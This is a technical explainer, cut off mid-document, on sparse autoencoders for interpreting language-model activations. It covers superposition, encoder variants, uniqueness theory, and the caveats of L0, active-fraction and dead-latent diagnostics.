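# Sparsity and fit diagnostics for sparse autoencoders

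## What a sparse autoencoder claims to find

A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary neural network that researchers use to interpret a larger one, usually a language model. It takes a vector of numbers from inside the larger network and approximates it as a weighted sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope that each entry stands for a single concept that a person could recognise, such as "French text" or "country". Sparsity and fit diagnostics routinely measure how many entries the sum uses, how often each entry is used, and how close the sum is to the original vector. These are easy to compute. It is harder to determine whether they are evidence that the dictionary holds the right entries, because that depends on the structure of the larger network's vectors.

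### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and each layer computes a vector of $d$ numbers, called the activation, for each token. The model dimension $d$ is 768 in a small model and several thousand in a large one.

The obvious way to read an activation is one coordinate, or neuron, at a time. In some image classifiers this works quite well, and researchers have found individual neurons that detect curves. In language models it mostly fails, because a typical neuron is polysemantic: it responds to several unrelated things. The usual response is to look at directions in the activation space rather than at single coordinates. Under the linear representation hypothesis, each feature (a concept that the model itself uses) has its own direction $w_i$, and an activation is approximately the sum of the directions of whatever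 features are present, each scaled by its strength $f_i$:

$$x \approx \sum_i f_i\, w_i$$

*Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) gives the example of the token "Canada", whose activation might be a sum of directions for "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun".

A space of $d$ dimensions has at most $d$ mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model plausibly needs to represent far more than $d$ concepts. It can do so if the directions overlap slightly, because the number of almost-perpendicular directions grows exponentially with $d$. When a network represents more features than it has dimensions in this way, it is called superposition.

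*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) represents three features as unit vectors $w_1, w_2, w_3$ in a plane, at 120° to each other, so that the dot product of any two is $-\tfrac12$. If only the first feature is present, with strength 2, the activation is $2w_1$, and its dot products with the three directions are 2, −1 and −1. The two negative values are interference from the overlap between directions. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, removes them and gives the correct strengths, (2, 0, 0). If the first two features are both present with strength 2, the dot products are 1, 1 and −2, and the ReLU gives (1, 1, 0), which identifies the right features but at half their strength. If all three are present with strength 2, the directions cancel and the activation is zero, the same as when no feature is present, so no method can distinguish these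 two cases from the activation.

So superposition works as long as few features are present at once. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Toy Models of Superposition* by training tiny networks to store five features of varying importance in two dimensions. When the features were nearly always present, the network stored the two most important on perpendicular axes and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks. But if something similar happens in language models, the features exist, and finding them means working out which few were added together to produce each activation.

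### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

A sparse autoencoder attempts this with two linear maps and a nonlinearity between them. Given an activation $x$ of length $d$, it computes

$$z = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The encoder turns $x$ into a code $z$ with $m$ entries, where the width $m$ is normally much larger than $d$. Each entry belongs to one latent. Row $j$ of $W_{\text{enc}}$ determines when latent $j$ fires and how strongly, and the function $\sigma$ sets most entries to zero. The decoder multiplies each nonzero entry by its own column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, a direction in activation space, and adds the results to get the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are called the dictionary. The biases $b_{\text{enc}}$ and $b_{\text{dec}}$ are learned offsets. For the three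 features in the plane, an autoencoder with $w_1, w_2, w_3$ as the rows of $W_{\text{enc}}$ and the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$, zero biases, and a ReLU for $\sigma$ performs exactly the reading described above.

Calling the entries "latents" distinguishes them from the model's features. Older papers use "feature" for both, which presupposes that the entries correspond to the model's features, a claim that needs evidence.

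Training uses no labels. It adjusts all the weights to minimise a loss that, in the general form used by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, has three terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, \mathcal{S}(z) + \alpha\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalises codes with too much activity, and the coefficient $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty. The third, which some variants omit, is meant to revive dead latents, which no longer fire.

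The main variants differ in how they keep the code sparse, and so in how the user controls L0, the average number of latents active per token.

The oldest variant uses a ReLU and sets $\mathcal{S}(z)$ to the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of the code's entries. A larger $\lambda$ gives a sparser code, but the resulting L0 is not known until after training. The penalty also shrinks the code's entries. For a single latent with a unit-length direction and a true strength of $a$, minimising $(a - z)^2 + \lambda z$ gives $z = a - \lambda/2$, so the latent fires too weakly by $\lambda/2$ even when its direction is perfect. If $a$ is below $\lambda/2$, it does not fire at all.

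Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, avoid this with TopK, which keeps the $k$ largest entries of the code, sets the rest to zero and drops the penalty from the loss. Every token then gets $k$ active latents, however simple or complicated it is. BatchTopK instead keeps the $b \times k$ largest entries across a batch of $b$ tokens, so one token can use more latents than another while the average stays at $k$. After training, users replace this rule with a single threshold shared by all latents, so that a token's code doesn't depend on the other tokens in its batch.

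JumpReLU has a separate learned threshold $\theta_j$ for each latent from the start. An entry above its threshold passes through unchanged, and an entry below it becomes zero. The thresholds alone do not fix L0, so the loss still needs a sparsity penalty with a coefficient.

| Variant | Which entries survive | Sparsity penalty | How the user sets L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | those above zero | L1 norm of the code | indirectly, through $\lambda$ |
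| TopK | the $k$ largest for each token | none | directly, the same $k$ for every token |
| BatchTopK | the $b \times k$ largest in a batch | none | directly, $k$ on average over a batch |
| JumpReLU | those above the latent's own threshold $\theta_j$ | a penalty on activity | indirectly, through $\lambda$ |

In practice, direct and indirect control of L0 differ mostly in convenience. To compare architectures at equal L0, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso wrote a controller that adjusts $\lambda$ during training until an L1 or JumpReLU autoencoder reaches a chosen target L0. The user still has to choose a target for all four variants.

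### Why sparsity might single out the right directions

Good reconstruction cannot identify the features by itself, because a dictionary with more directions than dimensions can rebuild the same activation in infinitely many ways. The three directions in the plane sum to zero, so the activation $2w_1$ also equals $3w_1 + w_2 + w_3$, $4w_1 + 2w_2 + 2w_3$, and so on. The code (2, 0, 0) stands out only because it has the fewest nonzero entries, and the case for sparse autoencoders depends on the assumption that the sparsest code is also the true one.

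For that to make sense there had better be only one sparsest code. Donoho and Elad (2003), in *Optimally sparse representation in general (nonorthogonal) dictionaries via ℓ1 minimization*, found a condition that guarantees it. It uses a quantity they named the spark of a dictionary $D$: the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent, meaning that some weighted sum of them, with no weight equal to zero, cancels out. If an activation has an exact code $z$, and the number of nonzero entries $\lVert z \rVert_0$ satisfies

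$$\lVert z \rVert_0 < \frac{\text{spark}(D)}{2}$$

then every other exact code has more nonzero entries than $z$. The proof, which Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad (2009), in *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals*, set out in a few lines, is short enough to give here. Let $z$ and $y$ be two different codes for the same activation. Their difference, fed through the dictionary, gives zero, so it must have at least $\text{spark}(D)$ nonzero entries. Those entries have to come from $z$ or from $y$. If $z$ supplies fewer than half of them, $y$ supplies more than half.

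In the plane, any two of the three directions are independent and all three together are not, so the spark is 3 and the bound is 1.5. A code with one active latent is safe. A code with two is not: $w_1 + w_2$ equals $-w_3$, which needs only one entry. (A ReLU autoencoder cannot produce that particular alternative, since its latents are never negative. The confusion between "all three present" and "none present" survives the restriction.)

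Computing the spark of a large dictionary means searching through subsets of its directions, which is hopeless at realistic sizes. There is a weaker condition that anyone can check. Let $\mu(D)$, the mutual coherence, be the largest absolute cosine similarity between two different directions. The sparsest code is then unique whenever

$$\lVert z \rVert_0 < \frac12\left(1 + \frac{1}{\mu(D)}\right)$$

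With $\mu = \tfrac12$ in the plane, this gives 1.5 again. Bruckstein and colleagues show that if an exact code has fewer nonzero entries than this bound, it has both the smallest L1 norm and the fewest nonzero entries of any exact code. This is a large part of why an L1 penalty is a respectable substitute for the number of active latents, which is much harder to minimise.

The synthetic benchmark of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso has a more realistic scale, with 16,384 known feature directions in 768 dimensions and an average of 34 active features per input. The absolute cosine similarity between a direction and its closest neighbour averages about 0.15, so $\mu$ is at least 0.15 and the coherence bound covers codes with at most 3 active features. No arrangement of that many directions in 768 dimensions could raise this limit above 14. The spark condition covers codes with up to 384 active features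 if the directions are drawn at random, since their spark is then 769 with probability one. So a unique sparsest code probably does exist for data like these, but the coherence bound, which can be checked and comes with a guarantee for L1, covers far fewer active features than an average input has.

A bigger gap between the theorem and practice is that Donoho and Elad take the dictionary as given, while a sparse autoencoder has to learn both the dictionary and the code. Garfinkle and Hillar (2019), in *On the Uniqueness and Stability of Dictionaries for Sparse Representation*, give general conditions under which the dictionary that yields the sparsest codes is unique, and stays nearly so when the data are noisy. But these results concern the sparsest codes possible, whereas an autoencoder finds only the codes that one linear map and a simple nonlinearity can compute. Theory specific to autoencoders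 is less encouraging. Shi and colleagues review one analysis in which the best possible autoencoder recovers the true features only under stringent sparsity conditions, and another that traces dead latents and other familiar defects to the training objective. Nobody knows whether the assumptions behind the favourable results hold for a real language model.

### Three claims that need separating

When someone says that a sparse autoencoder "works", they may mean that its code is sparse, that its reconstruction is good, or that its latents match the model's features. People often conflate these claims.

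A code of all zeros is as sparse as possible but reconstructs nothing useful. A code can also be sparse and give perfect reconstruction while its latents mean nothing. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide autoencoder with one active latent per token could have a dictionary entry for every possible activation vector. Its L0 would be 1 and its error zero, but it would amount to a lookup table. Real autoencoders are not infinitely wide, but the example shows that sparsity and reconstruction scores can improve without bringing the dictionary any closer to the features.

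L0 and the firing rates of individual latents measure the sparsity of the code, while explained variance and loss recovered measure the quality of the reconstruction. Researchers use these numbers as evidence that the latents match the language model's features, because nobody has a list of the true features to check the match directly. If activations are sparse sums of feature directions, and only one dictionary explains them sparsely, then a dictionary that gives a sparse and accurate code is probably the right one. Both premises are empirical, and neither L0 nor explained variance tests them. Even a confirmed match would not show whether the network uses the feature for anything, which takes an intervention to find out.

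Three failures, all of which can coexist with respectable diagnostics, have names of their own:

- **Feature splitting** happens when several latents divide up what is a single feature of the model, each firing on a part of its range.
- **Feature absorption** happens when the latent for a general feature fails to fire on some inputs where that feature is present, because a more specific latent has taken over its share of the direction.
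- **Feature hedging** happens when an autoencoder without enough latents to represent correlated features separately mixes components of several features into one latent.

In absorption, the sparsity objective favours an incorrect dictionary. Suppose "dog" never occurs without "animal", and call their directions $w_{\text{dog}}$ and $w_{\text{animal}}$. A correct dictionary needs two active latents for every dog. When the two features have equal strength, a dictionary that replaces $w_{\text{dog}}$ with $w_{\text{dog}} + w_{\text{animal}}$ needs only one and reconstructs the input just as exactly. This dictionary has a lower L0, but its "animal" latent is inactive on dogs. The uniqueness theorem does not rule this out, because it compares codes within one dictionary, not across two. Hedging similarly departs from the correct dictionary, but it lowers reconstruction error rather than L0. Chanin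 and Garriga-Alonso find a closely related mixing of correlated features when L0 is set too low, even in an autoencoder with enough latents to represent every feature separately.

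## How many latents are active at once

The most direct check on the sparsity of a code is to count its nonzero entries. L0 is the average of that count, which *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) writes as

$$L_0 = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\, \lVert z(x) \rVert_0$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of activations. Dividing by the width gives the active fraction, $L_0/m$, which is the share of the dictionary in use on an average input. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, mentions it among the things that implementations often monitor. Both numbers take minutes to compute. But an autoencoder that has disentangled nothing at all can have an active fraction of 3%, so it matters what one compares them with.

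### Computing the count

To measure L0, a researcher runs the language model over text that the autoencoder did not train on, collects each token's activation at the chosen layer, encodes it, and counts the latents with values above some cut-off. L0 is the mean of these counts. If three tokens have 20, 31 and 45 active latents, L0 is 32. In an autoencoder with 16,384 latents, that means about 0.2% are active per token on average.

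A latent usually counts as active if its code entry is positive, as in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's synthetic benchmark. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Chaudhry, Yano and Monod, 2026) instead uses a small positive cut-off $\epsilon$. This excludes negligible positive entries but makes L0 depend on the scale of the code entries. Doubling a decoder column and halving the matching code entry changes neither the reconstruction nor the number of positive entries, but it can push an entry below $\epsilon$. Fixing the decoder columns at unit length prevents this rescaling, though the scale of the activations still matters. Gao and colleagues rescale every activation to length 1, while Chaudhry and colleagues rescale to length $\sqrt{d}$. For $d = 768$, the same $\epsilon$ is about 28 times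 stricter under Gao and colleagues' convention.

The mean number of active latents also depends on which tokens are counted. Many pipelines put a special token at the start of each text. Gao and colleagues found that in most layers of GPT-2 small, activations at the first position have more than ten times the norm of the others and are very easy to reconstruct relative to their size. When Bussmann and colleagues plotted the number of active latents per token, the start-of-text token formed a separate peak at the low end. If that token uses one latent and every other token uses 32, including it lowers the mean from 32 to 31.8 in texts of 128 tokens, and to 28.1 in prompts of 8 tokens. Padding tokens, which some pipelines add to bring short texts up to a common length, can distort the mean much more, because a batch of short texts may consist mostly of padding. Chaudhry and colleagues avoid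 padding by packing texts end to end.

Text length may also affect L0. Gao and colleagues, who used 64-token texts, found later tokens harder to reconstruct and suspect that those tokens carry more features. If so, an L0 measured on 64-token texts may not hold for texts of 2,048 tokens.

For language models, one input is normally one token, as *Latent Terms* (2026) notes, but some work encodes larger units. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) trains TopK autoencoders on embeddings of whole paper abstracts, with $k$ from 16 to 128, so an L0 of 64 there means 64 active latents for an entire abstract. This is not directly comparable to a per-token L0, because an autoencoder with 32 active latents per token could use anywhere between 32 and 4,096 different latents over a 128-token text.

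The mean number of active latents doesn't show how much the number varies between tokens. It is essentially constant for TopK, but one of Bussmann and colleagues' BatchTopK autoencoders used a single latent on some tokens and more than 80 on others. Chaudhry and colleagues report the standard deviation and the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles next to the mean, which is enough to distinguish a code that uses about 32 latents on every token from one that uses 5 on most tokens and several hundred on a few.

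### Why a high count is a warning

Instead of counting the active latents on each token, one can count the tokens on which each latent fires. The total is the same, so if $p_j$ is the density of latent $j$,

$$L_0 = \sum_{j=1}^{m} p_j$$

and the active fraction is the average density. An autoencoder with 2,048 latents and an L0 of 512 therefore has latents that fire, on average, on one token in four. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) calls a latent dense above one token in ten. Not many nameable concepts are present in a quarter of all tokens, so a dictionary like this probably consists largely of mixtures.

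A second problem with a high count is that, as L0 approaches the model dimension $d$, good reconstruction stops being evidence that the dictionary contains the right directions. An activation is a list of $d$ numbers, so any $d$ linearly independent directions, even random ones, can reconstruct every activation exactly if the weights can be chosen freely.

### The copying code

An extreme case makes this concrete. Give the autoencoder two latents for each coordinate $i$ of the activation, one for positive values and one for negative values:

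$$z_{i+} = \max(x_i, 0), \qquad z_{i-} = \max(-x_i, 0), \qquad \hat{x}_i = z_{i+} - z_{i-} = x_i$$

The encoder rows and the decoder directions are the coordinate axes and their negatives, and all biases are zero. The activation $(3, -2)$ gets the code $(3, 0, 0, 2)$, which the decoder turns back into $(3, -2)$. The autoencoder reconstructs every activation perfectly, so the language model's predictions do not change. But each latent is just the positive or negative part of one neuron's activation. If the neuron responded to several unrelated things, its two latents together still respond to them, so the code has not disentangled anything.

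Exactly one latent in each pair fires whenever the coordinate is nonzero, so L0 equals $d$.

Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, describe the same failure with one latent per coordinate. They say a naively designed autoencoder without a sparsity constraint would learn this solution. One latent per coordinate is enough if the entries of $b_{\text{dec}}$ are so negative that $x - b_{\text{dec}}$ is always positive. Any $d$ perpendicular directions, including random ones, work as well as the coordinate axes, so there are infinitely many copying codes with perfect reconstruction.

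With $m = 2d$, the active fraction of the copying code is 50%, which is clearly not sparse. If we widen the dictionary to $m = 32d$, the ratio that Solinsky and Pakhomov use for their own autoencoders, and leave the additional $30d$ latents dead, the code does exactly what it did before, but its active fraction falls to $d/32d$, or 3.1%.

A count of dead latents would expose this trick, since 94% of the dictionary never fires. Dividing L0 by the number of living latents would bring the active fraction back to 50%. But if the additional latents each fire faintly on one token in 100,000, a dead-latent count over ten million tokens will be close to zero. For $d = 768$, these latents add only 0.23 to L0, so the active fraction stays at 3.1%. The ratio of L0 to $d$ is 100% in both cases.

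The problem affects trained autoencoders as well as contrived examples. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) applies a BatchTopK autoencoder with 1,024 latents and $k = 64$ to the 256-dimensional activations of a network that generates molecules. The autoencoder's L0 is only a quarter of $d$, but its active fraction is 6.3%, twice that of the widened copying code, so ranking the two by active fraction would make the copying code look sparser.

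| Autoencoder | L0 | Width $m$ | Dimension $d$ | L0 / $m$ | L0 / $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying code, $m = 2d$ | 768 | 1,536 | 768 | 50% | 100% |
| Copying code, $m = 32d$, the rest dead | 768 | 24,576 | 768 | 3.1% | 100% |
| *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* | 64 | 1,024 | 256 | 6.3% | 25% |
| Bussmann and colleagues, narrowest on GPT-2 small | 32 | 3,072 | 768 | 1.0% | 4.2% |
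| Bussmann and colleagues, widest on GPT-2 small | 32 | 24,576 | 768 | 0.13% | 4.2% |

So L0 has to be compared with $d$ as well as $m$. A low ratio to $d$ rules out a full copy of the activation, but not a partial one. An autoencoder could keep only the $k$ perpendicular directions along which activations vary most. Its L0 would be $k$, which could be small, but its latents would be just as dense as those of a full copy. How well such a code reconstructs the activation depends on how much of the variance lies in those directions, so L0 has to be reported with a measure of reconstruction.

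### The dense regime in GPT-2 small

In 2024, Gao and colleagues looked for solutions of this kind in TopK autoencoders for GPT-2 small, where $d$ is 768. They reasoned that as $k$ approaches $d$, a code built on the directions of greatest variance might become competitive with a sparse one. To test for this, they divided the average density of the $d$ densest latents by L0.

Multiplying the result by $d$ makes it easier to interpret, since it gives the share of all firings that come from the $d$ densest latents. This share ranges from $d/m$, when all latents fire equally often, to 100%, when only $d$ latents ever fire. The minimum is 2.3% for a dictionary of 32,768 latents and 38% for one of 2,048, so comparisons across widths have to account for this difference.

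For some settings, Gao and colleagues found many dense latents. These solutions began to appear around $k = 256$ and were pronounced at $k = 512$, two thirds of $d$. Two of their quality measures deteriorated at the same point:

- They took 61 labelled classification tasks, such as sentiment or the language of a text, and looked for the single latent that best predicted each label. Performance improved as $k$ grew, then got worse.
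- They removed latents one at a time and measured how widely the change spread over the model's output vocabulary, for the current token and those after it. With larger $k$ the effects became more concentrated, which they considered a good sign, but at $k = 512$ this trend reversed.

At $k = 512$, the reconstruction error also depended much less on the number of latents than it did at smaller $k$. This is consistent with a code that relies on one common set of directions, since additional latents would improve such a code little. Gao and colleagues report anecdotally that the latents were also noticeably harder to interpret.

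An automatic method that explains latents by the token patterns on which they fire did better than it should have on the autoencoder with 2,048 latents and $k = 512$. This happened because it is trivially easy to predict that a latent will fire when it fires on a very large share of tokens.

These results show that trained autoencoders can end up with dense dictionaries, and that these dictionaries are worse by two fairly independent standards. The results cover only one value of $d$, so they can't distinguish a limit of two thirds of $d$ from a fixed limit of about 500 latents. The copying argument supports the ratio, but settling the question would require a sweep over models of different dimensions.

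Most researchers choose L0 in absolute terms. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager et al., 2025) recommends comparing new methods at several L0 values between 20 and 200, the range in which earlier work found the most interpretable latents. Its experiments on two language models go up to an L0 of 1,000, which is 43% of $d$ in Gemma-2-2B ($d = 2{,}304$) and more than $d$ in Pythia-160M ($d = 768$).

### Why no cut-off holds everywhere

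The right fraction of active latents depends on how many features are really active on a typical input and how wide the dictionary is. Both vary from case to case, so a fixed rule such as "an active fraction below 1% is sparse enough" won't work in general.

In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's synthetic data, an average input contains 34 of 16,384 features, so a perfect dictionary of the same size has an active fraction of 0.21%. Adding another 16,384 latents that never fire would halve this fraction without making the dictionary any better. A dictionary with only 4,096 latents, each matching one of the more common features, could have a fraction as high as 0.83% without any latent firing when it shouldn't. In the original dictionary, a code with 163 active latents would pass the 1% rule, even though that is nearly five times the correct number.

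Bussmann and colleagues' experiments on GPT-2 small show the same effect of width in real autoencoders. They held L0 at 32 while increasing the number of latents from 3,072 to 24,576, so the active fraction fell by a factor of eight.

The rule also does not cover the danger of an L0 that is too low. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that, for a simplified TopK autoencoder, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the reconstruction error when $k$ is below the true L0.

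Nobody knows the true L0 for a language model, and there may not be one. Chaudhry and colleagues argue that L0 in interpretability is typically a design choice that balances interpretability against reconstruction, whereas in classical compressed sensing, the recovery of sparse signals from few measurements, the number of nonzero entries is an unknown but fixed property of the data. On this view, some values of L0 are more useful than others, but none is correct. However, if activations really are sums of a definite set of features, each activation contains some number of them, and an autoencoder that has to use fewer will distort the features it finds. Most of the case for sparse autoencoders assumes that activations are such sums, so it is hard to treat L0 as purely a design choice while claiming that the latents are the model's own features.

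### When L0 is a setting

Under TopK, the user chooses $k$ and $m$ before training, which fixes the active fraction at $k/m$, so measuring it afterwards tests nothing about the dictionary. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control in Text-to-Speech* (2026) reports that the average active fraction matches the theoretical value of 32/4,096, about 0.0078, "confirming proper sparsity enforcement". The match confirms only that the code kept 32 entries, and a dictionary of random directions would give the same fraction.

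The check is still useful for catching programming errors. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* includes a unit test that confirms the mean count over a batch equals $k$. A TopK count can also fall below $k$ if the implementation discards negative entries and fewer than $k$ are positive. Gao and colleagues found that this almost never happens for reasonable values of $k$, so a shortfall would be worth investigating.

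A fixed $k$ doesn't guarantee that each latent fires rarely. If the same 32 latents fired on every token, L0 would be 32, and only the firing rates of individual latents would show that each of those 32 had a density of 1.

With ReLU and JumpReLU autoencoders, L0 is an outcome of training, so measuring it is informative. The penalty coefficient can't replace this measurement because the same L0 can require different coefficients in different models. To match L0 values of 16, 32 and 64 with JumpReLU, Bussmann and colleagues used coefficients of 0.004, 0.0018 and 0.0008 on GPT-2 small, but 0.02, 0.005 and 0.001 on Gemma 2 2B. They also point out that the original JumpReLU work picked the autoencoders closest to a target L0 from a sweep, so it compared autoencoders with significantly different sparsity. A difference in reconstruction between two such autoencoders may be due only to their difference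 in L0.

### Latents near the cut-off

L0 counts each latent as either on or off. Whether a latent near the cut-off counts as on can depend on details that have little to do with the language model.

An L1 penalty leaves many latents barely active, because it shrinks the entries of the code and a latent just strong enough to survive it fires at almost zero. Such a latent adds almost nothing to the reconstruction but counts as much towards L0 as the strongest latent on the token. TopK and JumpReLU avoid this because each entry is either zero or at least as large as a cut-off. Gao and colleagues credit TopK's removal of small activations with making randomly chosen examples of a latent's activity more consistent in meaning. They also report that training a ReLU autoencoder with a weak L1 penalty and then cutting off its small activations sometimes works better than training with a stronger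 penalty to reach a similar L0. The same weights can therefore have quite different L0 values, depending on the activation rule used when measuring L0.

BatchTopK autoencoders undergo such a change of rule as a matter of course, when a fixed threshold replaces the selection across a batch. To set the threshold, Bussmann and colleagues record the smallest surviving entry in each of a number of batches and take the average:

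$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_X\big[\min\{z_{ij}(X) : z_{ij}(X) > 0\}\big]$$

where $z_{ij}(X)$ is the entry of latent $j$ for token $i$ in batch $X$. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes the thresholded form as equivalent to the training rule, but that can only be true approximately. In any particular batch, an entry that lies between $\theta$ and the batch's own cut-off changes status. And nothing now forces the average count to equal $k$. On text that gives systematically larger entries than the training text, more latents will pass and L0 will rise. The L0 of a converted BatchTopK autoencoder is a measurement again, and researchers should take it on the data they intend to study.

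Gao and colleagues took an ordinary TopK autoencoder and replaced TopK with a fixed threshold at test time. Reconstruction was equally good as long as the resulting L0 stayed below the training value, but it was worse when L0 rose above that value.

Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, measured the effect that activity near the cut-off can have. An attribution graph maps how latents at one layer influence latents at a later one. Researchers use it to predict the effect of switching a latent off, and the standard method treats the set of active latents at the later layer as fixed. Li tested this assumption on five public pairs of TopK autoencoders for small Pythia language models by setting one active latent to zero at a time.

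The set of active latents at the next layer changed in 74% to 89% of cases, depending on the pair. L0 normally stays the same when this happens, because under TopK one latent enters for each one that leaves. The set changes often because the inactive latent with the highest score (its entry before selection) typically missed the cut-off by a small fraction of the cut-off's value. A tiny increase in score can therefore activate it, and its entry then jumps from zero to about the cut-off. When the set changed, the latents that entered or left accounted for 73% to 84% of the total squared change in the code. In a ReLU pair, some latent crossed zero in 69% of cases, but these latents accounted for only about 5% of the change, because their entries were close to zero before and after.

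The language model itself probably does not change this abruptly. Li devised a prediction that reselects the active latents after each intervention, and on one pair of autoencoders it reduced the median relative error in the predicted code from 0.739 to 0.121. But when Li put the predicted codes back into the language model in a test of subject-verb agreement, the more accurate codes predicted the model's output less well than the less accurate ones did, and less well than assuming no change at all. The latents that entered or left changed the reconstruction more than the activation actually changed, and the reconstruction error shifted to cancel the excess. This was one task on one pair of autoencoders, but it suggests that much of the switching comes from the selection rule.

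Li also compared autoencoders trained from different random seeds, writing each direction from one run as a combination of a few directions from another. Using all of the second run's latents reproduced 85% of an attribution graph, measured by squared size, and using only its active latents reproduced 47%. Restoring the 10% of inactive latents closest to the cut-off recovered 73% of the difference, while restoring a random 10% recovered 11%. Two runs with the same L0 can therefore contain much of the same information but have different active latents.

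## How often each latent fires

L0 is the sum of all the latents' densities, so it doesn't show how activity is distributed among them. In a dictionary of 16,384 latents with an L0 of 100, the average density is 0.6%. Every latent might fire at about that rate, or 40 latents might each fire on half of all tokens and account for a fifth of all activity, while several thousand others might never fire.

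Trained autoencoders also differ in how evenly firing is spread across their latents. Chaudhry and colleagues compared two kinds of autoencoder on Pythia 70M, both with 4,096 latents and an L0 of about 128. In the TopK version, the busiest tenth of the latents produced 86% of all firings, for an average density of 27% in that tenth and 0.5% in the rest. In their own design, the adaptive elastic net, the busiest tenth produced 48%, for averages of 15% and 1.8%. The TopK version also had the higher explained variance (0.904 against 0.854), so someone comparing the two on L0 and explained variance alone would have favoured it without seeing that its firing was more concentrated.

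The Gini coefficient is 0 when all latents fire equally often and approaches 1 when a few do all the firing. It was 0.90 for TopK and 0.67 for the adaptive elastic net.

### The density histogram

To estimate the densities, a researcher encodes $N$ tokens, counts the number $n_j$ on which latent $j$ fires, and divides:

$$\hat{p}_j = \frac{n_j}{N}$$

The usual plot is a histogram of $\log_{10} \hat{p}_j$ over all latents. The logarithm is necessary because densities can range from one in a million to nearly one, and on a linear axis most latents would fall into the first bar. Zero has no logarithm, so some plots leave out latents that never fired. Others add a small constant to every density first, which puts these latents in a spike at the far left whose position depends only on the constant.

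To the right of this spike there may be a cluster of very rare latents, which often fire on fewer than one token in 10,000. A broad hump of latents that fire more often follows, and then a thin tail of dense latents that fire on more than one token in ten. Not every autoencoder has all four regions, and the boundaries are conventions. A visible gap between the very rare cluster and the hump is better evidence of two populations than any fixed boundary.

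The height of a bar in the density histogram shows how many latents fall in that range, not how much they contribute to L0. One latent with a density of 0.1 adds as much to L0 as 10,000 latents with a density of $10^{-5}$, so a few high-density latents that are barely visible in the histogram can account for much of L0. Weighting each latent by its density gives a second histogram that shows how much each density range contributes.

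Counting also produces artefacts at the left edge. With a million tokens, a latent that fires once lands at −6, one that fires twice at −5.7, and one that fires three times at −5.5, with nothing in between, so narrow bars will show gaps that the dictionary didn't cause. The estimates are also noisy there. If firings are independent, the relative standard error is about $1/\sqrt{n_j}$, which is 32% for a latent that fired ten times and 3% for one that fired a thousand times.

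### How much silence is enough

A latent with density $p$ stays silent through $N$ independent inputs with probability $(1-p)^N$. Setting this to 5% gives the largest density that is still compatible with the silence at 95% confidence:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/N} \approx \frac{3}{N}$$

If a latent never fires on a million tokens, we can be 95% confident that it fires on fewer than about three tokens in a million, but it may not be dead. A latent with a density of one in a million has a 37% chance of never firing on a million tokens, so if all 16,384 latents in a dictionary had that density, about 6,000 of them would look dead. The bound, about $3/N$ for $N$ tokens, applies only to a single latent picked in advance. To cover all 16,384 at once with the same confidence, the bound has to rise to about $12.7/N$.

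Neighbouring tokens are not independent, so a sample can miss a latent more easily than its density suggests. Suppose a latent responds to a subject found in one document in 10,000, and fires on a tenth of the tokens there. Its density is $10^{-5}$, so a million independent tokens would almost certainly include some on which it fires. But a million tokens might come from only 1,000 documents, and the chance that none of them covers the subject is 90%. If such a latent never fires in the sample, it is safer to let $N$ be the number of documents and conclude only that the latent fires in fewer than 0.3% of documents.

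Current papers differ on how much data a latent must fail to fire on before it counts as dead. Chaudhry and colleagues call a latent dead if its activation never exceeds a small cut-off during 10,000 training steps, which they put at 10 to 50 million tokens. They also record the share of latents that never fire in a single batch, but warn that this measure often counts rare, meaningful latents as dead. Bouchacourt and Brison (2026), in *Explanations that Transfer*, train TopK autoencoders on embeddings of medical texts and search queries. They count a latent as dead if it fires on none of the 244,600 passages in their corpus and none of the 1,400 training queries.

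| Criterion for "dead" | One input | Inputs | $3/N$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chaudhry and colleagues, one batch on Pythia 70M | a token | 8,192 | $3.7 \times 10^{-4}$ |
| Bouchacourt and Brison, training set | a passage or query | 246,000 | $1.2 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| Chaudhry and colleagues, 10,000 steps | a token | 10 to 50 million | $3 \times 10^{-7}$ to $6 \times 10^{-8}$ |

The bounds differ by a factor of several thousand, even before accounting for dependence between inputs. A percentage of dead latents therefore means little unless we know how many inputs it was measured on and what kind they were.

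Chaudhry and colleagues also compute a recovery rate, the share of latents silent in one window that fire in the next. In a finished autoencoder, a latent that recovers was firing rarely rather than dead. During training, it may also have been dead and started firing again because other weights changed.

### The very rare cluster

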